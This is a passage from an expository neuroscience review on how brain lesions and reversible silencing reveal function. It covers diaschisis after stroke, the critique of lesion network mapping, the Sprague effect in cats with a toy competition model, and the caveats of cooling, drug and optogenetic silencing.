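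The pooled figures are also weak evidence about recovery. With SPECT, the rate was 50% in the first week and 58% later, but these rates come from different patients, so they don't show whether the effect lasts in a given patient. Only six studies scanned the same people more than once, at intervals from three days to five years, and Jia and colleagues judged these studies too varied to combine.

### Whether it causes symptoms

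A change that scanners detect in half of all stroke patients does not necessarily affect what those patients can do. The best evidence that remote changes can affect behavior comes from damage below the cortex. Strokes on both sides of the thalamus can leave people apathetic and unable to start anything, much like patients with damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Scans of the thalamic patients show reduced blood flow in that part of the frontal lobes. The stroke may cause these symptoms by disabling the frontal cortex, or the thalamus and frontal cortex may work together to motivate and start actions, in which case losing either would cause the same symptoms. Most of this evidence comes from single cases or small series.

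Carrera and Tononi found much less evidence that diaschisis affects behaviour when the damage is to the cortex itself. They knew of no definite behavioural effect of crossed cerebellar diaschisis in humans, other primates or rodents, and no convincing effect of reduced activity in the opposite cortex. They suggest that damage to the thalamus may disturb cortical circuits more because some thalamic nuclei send axons widely through many layers of the cortex, while connections between cortical areas are more restricted.

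More recent reviews give more support to a link between crossed cerebellar diaschisis and worse outcomes. Sheng and colleagues report that patients whose crossed cerebellar diaschisis persists tend to have worse outcomes. *Mapping the Landscape of Diaschisis in Traumatic Brain Injury* (Evans, Tosun and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison in which stroke patients with crossed cerebellar diaschisis did worse on movement and cognition than patients without it. The groups were matched for age and for the type, side and location of the stroke.

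That list omits an important variable, lesion size. Two strokes in the same place can differ several-fold in volume. The larger one destroys more cortex and probably cuts more of the axons to the pons, so it would cause worse symptoms and reduce cerebellar activity more even if the cerebellum contributed nothing to the symptoms. A better test would compare patients with equally large lesions to see whether cerebellar activity still predicts how they do.

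In the first hours after a stroke, the dead tissue is surrounded by the penumbra, where cells are short of blood but still alive. According to Sheng and colleagues, diaschisis depends on the extent and severity of the blood shortage, not on the volume of dead tissue. Cells in the penumbra may also have stopped working, so a patient with a large penumbra could have both severe symptoms and marked diaschisis without one causing the other.

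The timing also casts some doubt on the causal claim. Several studies that Koukalova and colleagues review found that patients with less blood flow or energy use in the cerebellum scored worse on clinical scales. One of them found this link in the subacute stage, which begins about a week after the stroke, but not in the acute stage before it. If a sudden loss of input to the cerebellum were causing the early symptoms, the link should have appeared in the acute stage too.

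Changes in coupling have predicted recovery better. Páscoa dos Santos and Verschure describe a study that followed stroke patients over time. At first, coupling between the hemispheres was lower than normal and coupling within them was higher, and both gradually returned towards normal. These changes strongly predicted recovery in memory and language, but the location of the lesion better predicted visual and motor problems. This makes sense if memory and language depend on many areas working together, while moving a hand depends more on one pathway. The findings conflict, however, because another study linked higher coupling within the damaged hemisphere to better recovery of movement.

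Correlations of this kind probably can't settle whether remote changes contribute to a patient's deficits, but reversing a remote change and seeing whether the patient improves could. Researchers have tried to calm the overactive motor cortex opposite a stroke with magnetic pulses through the skull. Carrera and Tononi reviewed these attempts and found contradictory results, with no clear benefit. The studies used different doses and treated patients at different stages of recovery, so these results aren't strong evidence against diaschisis.

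### Lesion network mapping

Lesion network mapping is a popular method that is meant to find the remote regions behind a symptom without scanning the patients' brain activity. Aaron Boes and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to study symptoms that follow damage in many different places. One of their examples was peduncular hallucinosis, in which people have vivid visual hallucinations after a lesion, and the location of the lesion varies between patients.

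The researcher first marks each patient's lesion on a standard map of the brain. Then, for each patient, the researcher uses scans of healthy people at rest to map how closely activity at the lesion's location normally rises and falls with activity everywhere else in the brain. The researcher looks for regions that appear in the maps of most patients with the symptom, and takes these to form the network behind it. Studies have applied the method to amnesia, depression, addiction and criminality.

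The result is a prediction about where remote effects could occur. It differs from a measurement of diaschisis because the connectivity data come from other people, whose brains are intact. The method cannot tell whether a remote region has become quieter, become overactive or not changed. It also gives the same map for a patient on the day of the stroke and a year later, after a full recovery, because the lesion is still in the same place. (Despite the title of their paper, Chamanzar and colleagues measured SM's own brain activity.)

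In 2020, Alessandro Salvalaggio and colleagues tested how well connectivity inferred from healthy people predicts deficits in stroke patients. It predicted most deficits poorly. Lesion location and connectivity measured in the patients themselves both predicted them much better.

Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues went further in *Nature Neuroscience* in January 2026, questioning the foundations of the method. The basic problem is one of arithmetic. Averaged over patients, the value that the method gives to a region j is

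M(j) = Σ w(i) × C(i, j)

Here w(i) is the share of lesions that fall on location i, and C(i, j) is the correlation between i and j in healthy people. C is much the same in every study, and only the weights w depend on the patients. If the lesions are spread widely enough, M(j) approaches the average correlation of region j with the whole brain. Well-connected regions will then stand out whatever the symptom, as they would if the lesions were placed at random.

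Suppose a symptom follows lesions at either of two locations. A well-connected hub correlates at 0.6 with every location in the brain, and a smaller region correlates at 0.5 with these two locations and 0 with all others. The hub scores 0.6 on the map and the smaller region scores 0.5, so the hub looks more important, although it would score 0.6 for any other symptom too.

Defenders of the method reply that a proper study also maps lesions that do not cause the symptom and subtracts the result. In the example, these lesions give 0.6 to the hub and 0 to the smaller region, so after subtraction the hub drops to 0 and the smaller region stays at 0.5. They also point to disorders in which stimulating part of the mapped network relieves the symptom.

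The subtraction answers the objection about hubs if the comparison lesions are well chosen, but it does not show that the smaller region is involved in the symptom. Lesions at the two locations might cause the symptom on their own, or by damaging axons that pass beneath both. The smaller region would still score 0.5, because its activity is correlated with activity at those locations in healthy people. Finding out whether its activity changes after the lesion would require measuring it in the patients.

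## Lesions that improve performance

In *Interaction of cortex and superior colliculus in mediation of visually guided behavior* (1966), the neuroscientist James Sprague reported a second lesion that restored a behaviour the first had abolished.

Sprague removed a large area of visual cortex from one side of a cat's brain. A cat that has lost its left visual cortex stops responding to anything on its right. He then removed the superior colliculus on the other side, in this example the right one. Each of the two colliculi helps turn the eyes and head towards things in the opposite half of the visual field. After this second lesion, the cat began turning towards objects on its right again. Cutting the commissure, a bundle of axons that crosses between the two colliculi, also restored this response.

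Neurologists use the term "paradoxical facilitation" for an improvement after further damage, and this example is known as the Sprague effect. The recovery was not always complete. *Effect of Eye Patching in Rehabilitation of Hemispatial Neglect*, a review of a treatment for stroke patients, describes the blindness as only partially relieved.

Spontaneous recovery is a poor explanation because the blindness is stable. Dakos, Walker and colleagues (*Interhemispheric visual competition after multisensory reversal of hemianopia*, 2019) removed the left visual cortex from three cats. To test each cat's vision, one experimenter held it facing food while another brought a ping-pong ball into view at different angles. The cats' blindness on the right did not change over two and a half to three months of observation.

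Sprague proposed that the left colliculus was intact but suppressed, because it had lost its normal excitation from the left cortex while still receiving inhibition from the right side of the brain. Removing the source of that inhibition let it work again. Monakow's advice to rely on the symptoms that last would have failed here, because the remote suppression lasts for months.

### The source of the inhibition

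The inhibition seemed to come from cells outside the right colliculus whose axons only passed through it. Surgically removing the colliculus cuts these axons as well as removing its own cells. Injecting it with ibotenic acid, which kills cells but spares passing axons, does not restore orienting, according to *Seeing without a Scene*, a 2024 review of the brain's systems for spatial vision.

More than 40 structures on the opposite side send axons to each colliculus. Cutting only the rear half of the commissure was already known to restore orienting, so Wallace, Rosenquist and Sprague (1990), in *Ibotenic acid lesions of the lateral substantia nigra restore visual orientation behavior*, looked for the structures whose axons cross there. They injected a tracer into one colliculus in a normal cat and in a cat with that half cut, and compared which cells took it up. They then used ibotenic acid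 to destroy the structures they had identified in cats that were blind on one side. Small lesions in one part of the substantia nigra pars reticulata, a midbrain structure that steadily inhibits the colliculi, consistently restored orienting, but lesions of the other structures did not. The effective zone may have included some of the tissue just above the pars reticulata.

Larger lesions that included the same zone also failed, which is odd if the zone causes the problem. This may be because most of the right substantia nigra inhibits the right colliculus, so destroying all of it makes that colliculus more active and lets it compete more strongly with the left one.

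*Disinhibition of the superior colliculus restores orienting to visual stimuli* (1997) reports a more direct test, which blocked inhibition in the suppressed colliculus with bicuculline, a drug that blocks one type of GABA receptor. For several hours, three of eight cats regained the ability to turn towards objects in the blind half of the visual field. Neither the volume nor the acidity of the injection explained the recovery. The drug also set off approach and avoidance movements that the cats could not suppress, but these came within the first hour and were distinct from the recovery.

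This is good evidence that less inhibition can be enough, at least in some cats. Destroying the substantia nigra on the same side as the suppressed colliculus should also reduce the colliculus's inhibition, but Ciaramitaro and colleagues (1997), in *Ibotenic acid lesions of the substantia-nigra pars reticulata*, found that this did not restore orienting. Apparently it matters which inhibitory axons stop firing, not just how much inhibition is left.

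Whether the crossing axons survive also changes the effect of a collicular lesion in a cat whose cortex is intact. *Ibotenic acid lesions of the superior colliculus produce longer lasting deficits* (1996) compared two ways of destroying one colliculus. Four cats had it removed by aspiration, which also destroyed the axons in the commissure, and they recovered fully within four and a half weeks. In nine cats, ibotenic acid killed all the cells but spared the axons, and the blindness lasted 16.6 weeks on average. That average may be too low, because observation ended when the researchers killed the animal or removed its visual cortex on the other side. The method that destroyed more tissue therefore caused the shorter deficit, whereas in the orbitofrontal cortex the damage to passing axons caused the deficit.

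When the researchers removed the opposite visual cortex, the cats immediately recovered vision on the side that had been blind and went blind on the side that had been normal, opposite the cortical lesion. Sprague's cats, which had also lost the visual cortex on one side and the colliculus on the other, had regained vision on the side opposite the cortical lesion. The difference fits the idea that surviving axons in the commissure keep the remaining colliculus suppressed.

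### Cooling both sides

With permanent lesions, the cat might have relearned how to respond. Lomber and Payne (1996), in *Removal of two halves restores the whole*, instead used cooling, which stops neurons from signalling until they warm up. When they cooled a visual area of the parietal cortex on one side, the cat ignored objects in the opposite half of the visual field. This is called neglect, and it may be a failure of attention rather than sight. When they also cooled the matching area in the other hemisphere, the cat largely regained its responses to the neglected side. Cooling one colliculus and then both had the same effects.

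The improvement depends on the second area being cold, and the neglect returns when that area is rewarmed while the first stays cold. This is evidence against the idea that the second deactivation helps by making the cat relearn the task, since relearning should build up with practice and remain after the tissue warms up. Retraining can also restore vision, but on a different timescale. Dakos and colleagues restored vision in their three blind cats without a second lesion by repeatedly pairing a flash on the blind side with a sound from the same place, which took seven weeks of daily sessions.

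A reversible effect could still depend on adjustments that take seconds or minutes, or on slow changes that a permanent cortical lesion caused before the cooling began. Such slow changes can't explain Lomber and Payne's result, because both of their deactivations were temporary.

Cooling can also cancel the effects of a permanent lesion. In *Cancellation of visuoparietal lesion-induced spatial neglect* (2003), Payne, Lomber and colleagues destroyed the parietal area on one side and cancelled the resulting neglect by cooling the same area on the other. In *Restoration of visual orienting into a cortically blind hemifield by reversible deactivation* (2002), Lomber, Payne and colleagues made a much larger lesion in two cats, removing all the connected visual areas of one hemisphere. Cooling the opposite parietal area restored orienting to a "virtually normal level" throughout the blind half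 of the visual field. Cooling either of two neighbouring areas had no effect, so the recovery is unlikely to be a general effect of cold or of the apparatus. Neither the lesion nor the cooling affected the cats' ability to turn towards sounds.

In a third cat, they cooled the upper layers of the opposite colliculus. The recovery spread from the centre of the visual field towards the edge as the temperature changed. This result is harder to reconcile with the ibotenic acid experiments, in which killing the cells of that colliculus had not helped. The cold may have reached axons passing through, or silencing a colliculus for a few minutes may affect the other side differently from killing its cells weeks earlier.

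### The competition model

Hilgetag, Kötter and Young (1999), in *Inter-hemispheric competition of sub-cortical structures is a crucial mechanism*, explained these effects as competition between subcortical structures on the two sides of the brain. Each side inhibits the other, so when one is damaged, the intact side becomes more active and suppresses the damaged side further. A second lesion, on the intact side, restores the balance.

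A small version with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Let L and R be the activity of the left and right colliculus. Each receives 3 units of excitation from the eyes and 3 from the visual cortex on its own side, and inhibition from the other side subtracts half of the other colliculus's activity:

L = 6 − 0.5 × R

R = 6 − 0.5 × L

Activity cannot fall below zero. The cat turns right if L is above 0.5 and left if R is above 0.5. In the intact cat, both values settle at 4, because 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 4.

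Removing the left cortex cuts the excitation of the left colliculus to 3. If R stayed at 4, L would be 3 − 2 = 1, and the cat would still turn to the right. But a weaker left colliculus inhibits the right one less, so R rises, which lowers L further. They settle at L = 0 and R = 6, so the cat ignores everything on its right.

| What is removed | L | R | Turns right | Turns left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
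| Nothing | 4 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Left cortex | 0 | 6 | No | Yes |
| Right cortex | 6 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Left cortex and right colliculus | 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Left cortex and the inhibition between the sides | 3 | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Both cortices | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |

The model reproduces the Sprague effect, the effect of cutting the commissure and the recovery when both cortical areas are cooled, but it leaves out a lot. In the model, a cat without its right colliculus never turns left again, whereas real cats recovered from aspiration in a few weeks. A model cat without either colliculus cannot turn at all, but Lomber and Payne's cats mostly could when both were cooled. Either the cooling left part of each colliculus working or another pathway took over.

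*Functional circuitry underlying visual neglect* (Rushmore, Valero-Cabre and colleagues, 2006) tested the central prediction that R rises after damage on the left. The study used uptake of a glucose-like tracer to estimate how active different parts of the cat's brain were. During neglect, uptake fell in parts of the cortex and midbrain on the damaged or cooled side. It rose in the deeper layers of the opposite colliculus, but the study found no change in the opposite cortex. When cooling reversed the neglect, uptake on the intact side dropped to normal or below. Cooling a colliculus should lower its uptake anyway, so the cats whose cortex was cooled are the better test of the model.

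Competition may involve the cortex in other species. In *A frontal transcallosal inhibition loop mediates interhemispheric balance in visuospatial processing* (2023), rodents favoured one side after researchers silenced or damaged part of the frontal cortex in one hemisphere. Silencing the area in both hemispheres removed the bias. The researchers caution that other structures might have rebalanced behaviour.

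Competition alone can produce such an effect, without any learning or adjustment. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* reports a Sprague effect in a network of 19 neurons with fixed connections. Simulated evolution had built the network, leaving in place an input that overexcited part of it, then adding a negative feedback loop to cancel the overexcitation. Removing such a loop would make performance worse, and then removing the harmful input as well would improve it again. Someone who tested only the loop might conclude that it contributes a skill, when it actually cancels interference from another part of the network.

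### A human case

A similar recovery has occurred in at least one person. *Cortical Visual Impairment in Childhood* describes an adult with a midbrain tumour who neglected everything on the left. The neglect went away after the patient showed signs of damage to the superior colliculus on the side opposite the original lesion. *Autism Pathogenesis*, a review that cites what appears to be the same case, puts the original damage in the frontal lobe.

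The order of events fits the cat experiments, but the case is weaker evidence. Nobody could undo the second lesion to see whether the neglect came back, a tumour may affect more than one structure, and many patients recover from neglect without further damage.

A permanent second lesion could also help by making relearning easier, rather than by removing a competitor. Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Paradoxical lesions, plasticity and active inference*, simulated a person repeating spoken words. Damage to connections between regions caused a deficit that 100 trials of practice did not fully remove. A mild second lesion, to connections within a region, then increased the model's capacity to learn from experience. This mechanism could explain an improvement that develops over weeks in a patient, but not one that vanishes when cooled tissue warms up.

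### Where the lost function was

After Sprague's cortical lesion, the cat eventually began to orient again towards objects on the opposite side while its visual cortex was still missing, so other structures can direct this behaviour. The large, specific and lasting deficit before the recovery might, on its own, have suggested that only the visual cortex could do so. The cortex may still contribute in an intact cat. In the model, it supplies half of each colliculus's excitation, which the colliculus needs for as long as the other side is competing with it.

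Lomber and Payne concluded that the parietal area and the colliculus are both "essential for normal detection and orienting", but each is essential only while its counterpart on the other side is active. Their own cats could largely manage with the parietal area silenced on both sides.

A double dissociation would not have prevented the mistake. In the model, removing the left cortex abolishes turning to the right and spares turning to the left, and removing the right cortex does the opposite. But the cat turns both ways when both are removed, so the double dissociation does not show that each cortex contains the ability to turn towards one side. Young, Hilgetag and Scannell analysed models that reproduced the experimental effects and concluded that neither single nor double dissociations reliably show which structure performs a function.

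A defender of the original inference can reply that the restored behaviour may be a cruder one. Turning towards a ping-pong ball requires a cat to notice that something is there and roughly where, but not what it is. In Schneider's *Two Visual Systems* (1969), damage to the midbrain impaired locating objects and damage to the cortex impaired telling them apart. On that view, the second lesion reveals what the midbrain can do alone, and the cortex may still be the only place where the cat can distinguish a circle from a square. (Schneider's evidence is itself a double dissociation, so it is open to the same doubts.)

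Experiments on monkeys support part of this reply. After losing the primary visual cortex, monkeys gradually regain the ability to detect spots of light and look at them. *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision* describes work by Mohler and Wurtz, who damaged both this cortex and the part of the colliculus that handles the same region of the visual field. The monkeys became completely blind in that region, although collicular damage alone had not impaired detection. The limited vision that monkeys recover after the cortical damage therefore relies on the colliculus.

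Restored orienting to the formerly blind side can be strong and accurate, even without the visual cortex that serves that side. After retraining, Dakos and colleagues' cats responded correctly to single flashes on about 90% of trials on either side. When identical flashes appeared on both sides at once, two of the three cats chose the formerly blind side more often, on 61% and 86% of trials. These cats recovered through training rather than a second lesion, however, and the task only required them to approach a light. Shape recognition on the formerly blind side would also need to be tested to learn how much of their original vision has returned.

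## Reversible silencing by cooling, drugs and light

Lomber and Payne could make a cat's neglect disappear by cooling a second brain area and return by letting that area warm up again, which no permanent lesion could have shown. Reversible methods also let experimenters use each animal as its own control, repeat the same knockout many times, and delay testing until the effects of surgery have worn off. But none of these methods switches a region off cleanly. They differ in which cells and axons they stop, how quickly they act and how far they reach, and any of these differences can change the deficit.

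### Cooling

To cool the cortex, a surgeon places a small loop of tubing on its surface or inside a fold, and a pump later sends chilled alcohol through the loop. Cooke, Goldring and colleagues (2012), in *Fabrication of an inexpensive, implantable cooling device for reversible brain deactivation*, describe a soft silicone version in which a thermometer in the cortex controls the pump. It cooled the tissue from 37 to 20°C in less than three minutes and kept it within 0.3°C of the target for an hour. The tissue rewarms once the pump stops, but Slonina and colleagues note that firing rates can take up to an hour to recover.

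Moderate cooling can make neurons fire more easily. In *Synaptic transmission in the neocortex during reversible cooling*, Volgushev, Vidyasagar and colleagues (2000) recorded from neurons in slices of rat visual cortex at temperatures from 35 down to 7°C. A resting neuron stays below its firing threshold partly because potassium ions leak out of it. Cooling reduces this leak but has little effect on the channels that let sodium in, so the voltage across the cell's membrane moves towards the threshold by about 1.3 millivolts per degree. Signals from other neurons stay roughly as strong down to about 20°C, so at room temperature neurons often responded to stimuli that had been too weak above 30°C.

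Below about 20°C, the incoming signals shrank in every cell. The voltage also kept drifting until the sodium channels could no longer start a pulse, which finally silences a cold neuron. Some cells still fired at 7–10°C when the researchers stimulated their inputs.

The stimulating electrode for those last responses was 0.5 to 1.5 mm from the recorded cell, so pulses must have travelled along axons to reach it. Synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes its signal to the next, therefore weaken well before axons fail. At 15°C, a region may lose much of its output while signals from elsewhere still pass through it. Axons close to a loop held near freezing probably fail too. When Lomber and colleagues restored a cat's orienting by cooling the opposite colliculus, the cold could have blocked axons passing through that colliculus only if those axons became much colder than 20°C.

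Many researchers nevertheless treat 20°C as the temperature at which a region goes silent. Cooke and colleagues found that responses to touch disappeared at or below 20°C in rats, ferrets and monkeys. But Volgushev and colleagues cite recordings from living animals in which responses to visual stimuli usually disappeared only below 10°C and sometimes persisted at 5°C. The strength of the stimulus or the anaesthetic might explain part of this disagreement.

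The estimated size of the knockout depends heavily on the temperature at which neurons are assumed to fall silent. *Callosal Influence on Visual Receptive Fields* describes a 5 by 3 mm loop held at about 2°C. Tissue warms by 10–15°C per millimetre away from such a loop. At 12°C per millimetre, it reaches 20°C 1.5 mm from the loop, which gives a silenced area of 8 by 6 mm, the figure the experimenters used. If neurons fall silent only at 10°C, the edge is 0.67 mm from the loop and the area is about 6.3 by 4.3 mm, a little over half as large. Neurons in the ring between the two edges would then still be active, and some would be unusually easy to excite.

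Cold can also excite neurons indirectly. In *The Influence of Cold Temperature on Cellular Excitability of Hippocampal Networks*, all 25 recorded neurons fired when cooled, but only five did so after the researchers blocked their synaptic inputs. Most of the extra firing therefore depended on signals from other cells. Cooke and colleagues also found that cooling sometimes increased spontaneous firing, though it more often decreased it.

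Even moderate cooling makes neurons lose the ability to fire repeatedly, so a cooled region usually sends out fewer pulses overall. Volgushev and colleagues conclude that cooling is suitable for testing how one region affects a distant one, but not for studying what happens inside the cooled region.

Researchers check the spread of cold by moving a thermometer through the tissue. In the ferret experiment in *Acute Inactivation of Primary Auditory Cortex Causes a Sound Localisation Deficit*, the cortex stayed above 20°C more than 0.5 mm outside the cooling loop. Under the loop's centre, the tissue was below 20°C to a depth of about 1.75 mm, which includes all the layers in most of the auditory cortex.

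Smaller temperature changes spread much further. Orton, Poon and Rees (2012), in *Deactivation of the inferior colliculus by cooling demonstrates intercollicular modulation*, cooled one side of a hearing centre in the guinea pig midbrain. The other side cooled by an average of 4.3°C, which is far too little to silence it but may have changed how easily its neurons fired. They found no tissue damage after several hours of repeated cooling.

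The temperature of a cooling loop can differ from that of the brain tissue beneath it. *Macaque anterior cingulate cortex deactivation impairs performance* describes two monkeys with similar implants. One did the task with its loops at 1–3°C, but the other stopped working at those temperatures, so the experimenters kept its loops at 14–15°C. They suspect the first monkey's loops did not quite touch the brain, since a gap of half a millimetre could account for the difference. An electrode in the tissue is a better check than a thermometer on the loop alone, because it shows whether the neurons have stopped firing.

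### Drugs and engineered receptors

Cooling loops do not work well for deep structures, so researchers usually inject a drug there instead. Muscimol activates a type of GABA receptor and so inhibits neurons much as GABA does. It acts mainly on cell bodies and the branches that receive signals, and largely spares passing axons. Lidocaine, a common local anaesthetic, blocks the sodium channels that both cell bodies and axons need to fire, so it also interrupts signals that are only passing through the area.

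Lidocaine differs from muscimol much as aspiration differs from ibotenic acid. If lidocaine causes a deficit and muscimol in the same place does not, a likely explanation is that lidocaine also blocked passing axons, provided both drugs silenced the same cells.

That condition is hard to check, because nobody can see the drug spread. For lidocaine, *Auditory Cortex Basal Activity Modulates Cochlear Responses in Chinchillas* uses a simple formula that treats the affected tissue as a ball:

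volume = 4/3 × π × radius³

An injection of 3 microlitres should then reach about 0.9 mm in every direction. Doubling the radius would take eight times as much, or 24 microlitres. In practice, the drug's concentration falls gradually with distance, so the experimenters also measured the cortex's electrical response to clicks. They injected salt water as a control for the injection itself.

Bell and Bultitude describe another check, where researchers attach the drug to a compound that is visible on an MRI scan. The scan shows where the drug went, but not whether the neurons there stopped firing.

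Muscimol and similar drugs take about 10–20 minutes to work fully and wear off after a few hours, though traces of the effect can last up to a day. Over that time the drug spreads and breaks down, so the silenced volume keeps changing. An animal tested half an hour after the injection and again two hours later may effectively have a different knockout each time. Muscimol is still fast enough to reveal deficits that disappear with time after a permanent lesion, as in the song nucleus Nif and the motor cortex.

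Chemogenetics adds control over which cells the drug affects. Researchers use a virus, or breed genetically modified animals, to give chosen neurons an engineered receptor. A drug such as clozapine then activates the receptor, and in the silencing versions this reduces firing for minutes to hours. Bell and Bultitude caution that the method may reach only a fraction of the intended cells. Clozapine is also an antipsychotic that acts on the brain's natural receptors, so experimenters need to give the same dose to animals without the engineered receptor.

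### Light

In optogenetics, chosen neurons produce a protein that responds to light. Experimenters can use this to silence a region directly or indirectly. In the direct method, the excitatory neurons produce a protein that makes them harder to fire under light. In the indirect method, the inhibitory neurons produce channelrhodopsin, a protein that excites them under light, and they then silence neighbouring excitatory neurons.

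Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits*, compared eight optogenetic silencing methods in awake mice. Driving inhibitory neurons in genetically modified mice removed more than 80% of nearby excitatory firing with 0.5–1.5 milliwatts of light. Arch and Jaws, proteins that inhibit neurons directly by pumping ions across the membrane, needed roughly ten times as much light. GtACR1, a light-activated chloride channel, was the most sensitive and removed more than 80% of firing at 0.1 milliwatts.

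All these optical methods are far faster than cooling or drugs. When inhibitory neurons were driven, excitatory firing began to fall after about 4 milliseconds and was close to its lowest level after 18. Direct inhibition with Arch brought firing close to its lowest level in about 5 milliseconds.

The indirect method can backfire because inhibitory neurons also inhibit one another. Weak light on inhibitory neurons that make the protein somatostatin increased excitatory firing around the middle layer of the cortex, apparently because they silenced other inhibitory neurons that normally held the excitatory ones back. In another test, weak light on inhibitory neurons that make parvalbumin reduced their firing, although it was supposed to excite them. These neurons depend on input from the excitatory neurons, and losing this input outweighed the direct effect of the light.

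#### How far the silence spreads

Li and colleagues measured the spread of light and the spread of silencing separately, and found that silencing reached much further. Blue light fell to half its intensity within 0.135 mm to the side and 0.3 mm below the surface. When firing at the centre was down by 90%, silencing fell to half its central strength at more than 1 mm for most methods and at 0.8 mm for GtACR1. That distance was still about 0.5 mm when a virus confined channelrhodopsin to a small patch of cortex.

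Orange light filled a volume 28 times as large as blue light did but silenced an area of about the same size, so the spread of light cannot explain the spread of silencing. Li and colleagues attribute much of the spread to neurons around the target firing less because they lose excitation from the silenced cells. Consistent with this, both excitatory and inhibitory neurons in the surrounding cortex became quieter, and silencing 2 mm away lagged about 10 milliseconds behind silencing at the centre.

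This is a remote effect, like the reduced activity in regions connected to the site of a stroke, but it extends about a millimetre. A mouse's brain is only about 10 mm long, so a deficit after silencing one area may come from the area next to it. Li and colleagues suggest moving the light across the cortex, mapping the deficit at each point, and using the known spread to work out which area matters. Other researchers can measure the spread with their own equipment. *Open source laser-scanning photostimulation for neuroscience with Zapit* describes tests in which the laser was aimed at points up to 3 mm from the recording electrode.

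Silencing can also affect much more distant areas. Li and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which silencing the thalamus made cortical activity collapse, while silencing one side of a motor area hardly affected the other side, even though many axons connect them. Even fast silencing methods can have these distant effects, which a map of connections does not reliably predict.

#### What happens when the light goes off

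Many neurons fire more than usual just after the light goes off. In Li and colleagues' mice, firing rebounded to about 10% above the normal rate after half a second of silencing. After four seconds, the rebound was more than 30%, even with weak light, and took hundreds of milliseconds to fade. Silencing for a shorter time reduces the rebound, as does dimming the light over 100 milliseconds or more.

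Those mice were not doing a task, and rebounds may be larger when the cortex is more active. Shapiro, Michaud and Crowder (2025), in *Characterizing optogenetically mediated rebound effects in anaesthetized mouse primary visual cortex*, activated inhibitory neurons with light while showing mice striped patterns. The rebound was largest with the highest-contrast patterns, which excite the visual cortex most, so a test without a stimulus could underestimate it. Among the inhibitory cell types, activating parvalbumin cells produced the largest rebound. Individual neurons varied widely, and some stayed suppressed after the light went off.

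Rebound matters most in experiments that silence a region during one part of a trial. Slonina and colleagues describe a study in which mice had to remember a sound through a delay. Silencing the auditory cortex impaired them during the sound and early in the delay, but not late in it. Only a method as fast as silencing with light could separate these periods. But silencing early in the delay may cause a rebound later, so the experimenter needs to know how long the rebound lasts before deciding which period mattered.

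#### Axons, heat and visible light

GtACR1, a protein used to silence neurons with light, can also excite their axons. It lets chloride through the membrane, and because axons contain more chloride than cell bodies, opening the channel in an axon can trigger a spike. Li and colleagues used a version that stays mostly near the cell body, but some still reached the axons. Blue light above about 0.3 milliwatts caused a brief burst of firing before the silence, while light between 0.05 and 0.3 milliwatts silenced the cells strongly without the burst. Experimenters can detect the burst by recording in the first few milliseconds after the light turns on, but averaging over a whole second could hide it.

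Light also heats tissue, and heat alone can change how neurons fire. Li and colleagues consider this unlikely at 1.5 milliwatts, but it is a bigger concern with Arch and Jaws, which need more power. The standard control is to shine the same light into animals that lack the light-sensitive protein. If their behaviour changes too, silencing cannot be the only cause.

An animal may also see the light. Li and colleagues flashed a separate lamp throughout the period when the laser might come on, so that mice couldn't use the laser light as a cue. Slonina and colleagues point out that animals may also feel cooling, so it matters how silenced trials are rewarded. If only correct answers earn a reward, the animal can learn another way to solve the task. If the reward is random or guaranteed, the animal may stop trying on those trials, which would lower its performance even if the silenced region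 plays no part in the task.

### The eye-movement case

Bell and Bultitude use the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus to argue for temporary methods. Both areas send axons directly to the brainstem circuit that moves the eyes, and monkeys recover from the permanent loss of either one. Yet when lidocaine silenced the colliculus, stimulating the frontal eye field often failed to move the eyes.

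Results like this made reversible methods seem better than lesions, because they appeared to let researchers measure what a region does before the brain has time to reorganise. After a lesion, researchers measure what the brain can eventually do without the region.

But an immediate test can still pick up remote effects. The colliculus might supply the brainstem circuit with steady background excitation, as the drive did for the threshold unit. Without that excitation, signals from the frontal eye field could be too weak to move the eyes, even if the colliculus normally contributes nothing else.

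Lidocaine may also have blocked axons that only pass through the colliculus. Repeating the experiment with muscimol would test that explanation, but it would not rule out a loss of background excitation, because muscimol would remove that too.

Bray and colleagues give a reason to keep using permanent lesions. Temporary silencing can show that a behaviour depends on a region at that moment, but only a lasting loss shows whether the brain can adapt to being without it. Most reversible methods are hard to sustain for days or months. The results in the eye-movement case are therefore compatible. Lidocaine showed that the behaviour immediately depended on the region, and recovery after permanent lesions showed that the brain could overcome that dependence.

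### Auditory cortex across methods, species and tasks

In a review of the auditory cortex, Slonina and colleagues graded the deficits in published knockout experiments from none to severe, and found that the results of different knockouts can vary widely. This table gives some of their grades for knockouts of the primary auditory cortex, with or without neighbouring areas.

| Task | Animals | After permanent lesions | During temporary silencing |
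|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a sound | Rodents | None | Mild to severe |
| Telling two frequencies apart | Rodents | None to mild | Mild to severe |
| Detecting a short gap in a sound | Rodents | Moderate | Moderate |
| Judging whether a sound came from the left or right | Carnivores | Mild to moderate | Mild to moderate |
| Going to the source of a sound | Carnivores | Severe | Severe |

In the first two rows, temporary silencing can cause a much larger deficit than a permanent lesion. Rodents may normally use the auditory cortex to detect sounds and switch to another pathway after losing it. Alternatively, sudden silencing may disturb the thalamus, which can handle simple sounds but normally receives a lot of input from the cortex. Slonina and colleagues suggest that the cortex adjusts how the thalamus processes such sounds, which would fit the second explanation. We can't tell from the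 grades alone which explanation is right.

Results also vary with how a given method is applied. Muscimol caused a mild deficit in telling frequencies apart when researchers injected 400 nanolitres at each of four sites, but a severe one when they spread 20 micrograms over the surface of the cortex. The surface application may have reached more tissue. Optogenetic experiments produced deficits in sound detection that ranged from mild to severe, and the experiment with the severe deficit used larger injections of the virus.

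The effect of cooling also depends on exactly which area is cooled. In cats, cooling both the primary auditory cortex and the neighbouring dorsal zone caused a larger deficit in locating sounds than cooling either one alone. A cooling loop meant only for the primary cortex would therefore make that area seem more important than it is if it also chilled the dorsal zone. Cooling the posterior auditory field severely impaired cats' ability to locate sounds but not to tell rhythms apart, and cooling the anterior auditory field did the reverse.

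Rodents can still locate sounds after losing the auditory cortex, while carnivores and primates are severely impaired. Slonina and colleagues think this may be because carnivores and primates compare both the timing and the loudness of a sound at the two ears, whereas rats and mice rely on loudness. Combining several cues may depend on the cortex more than using just one does.

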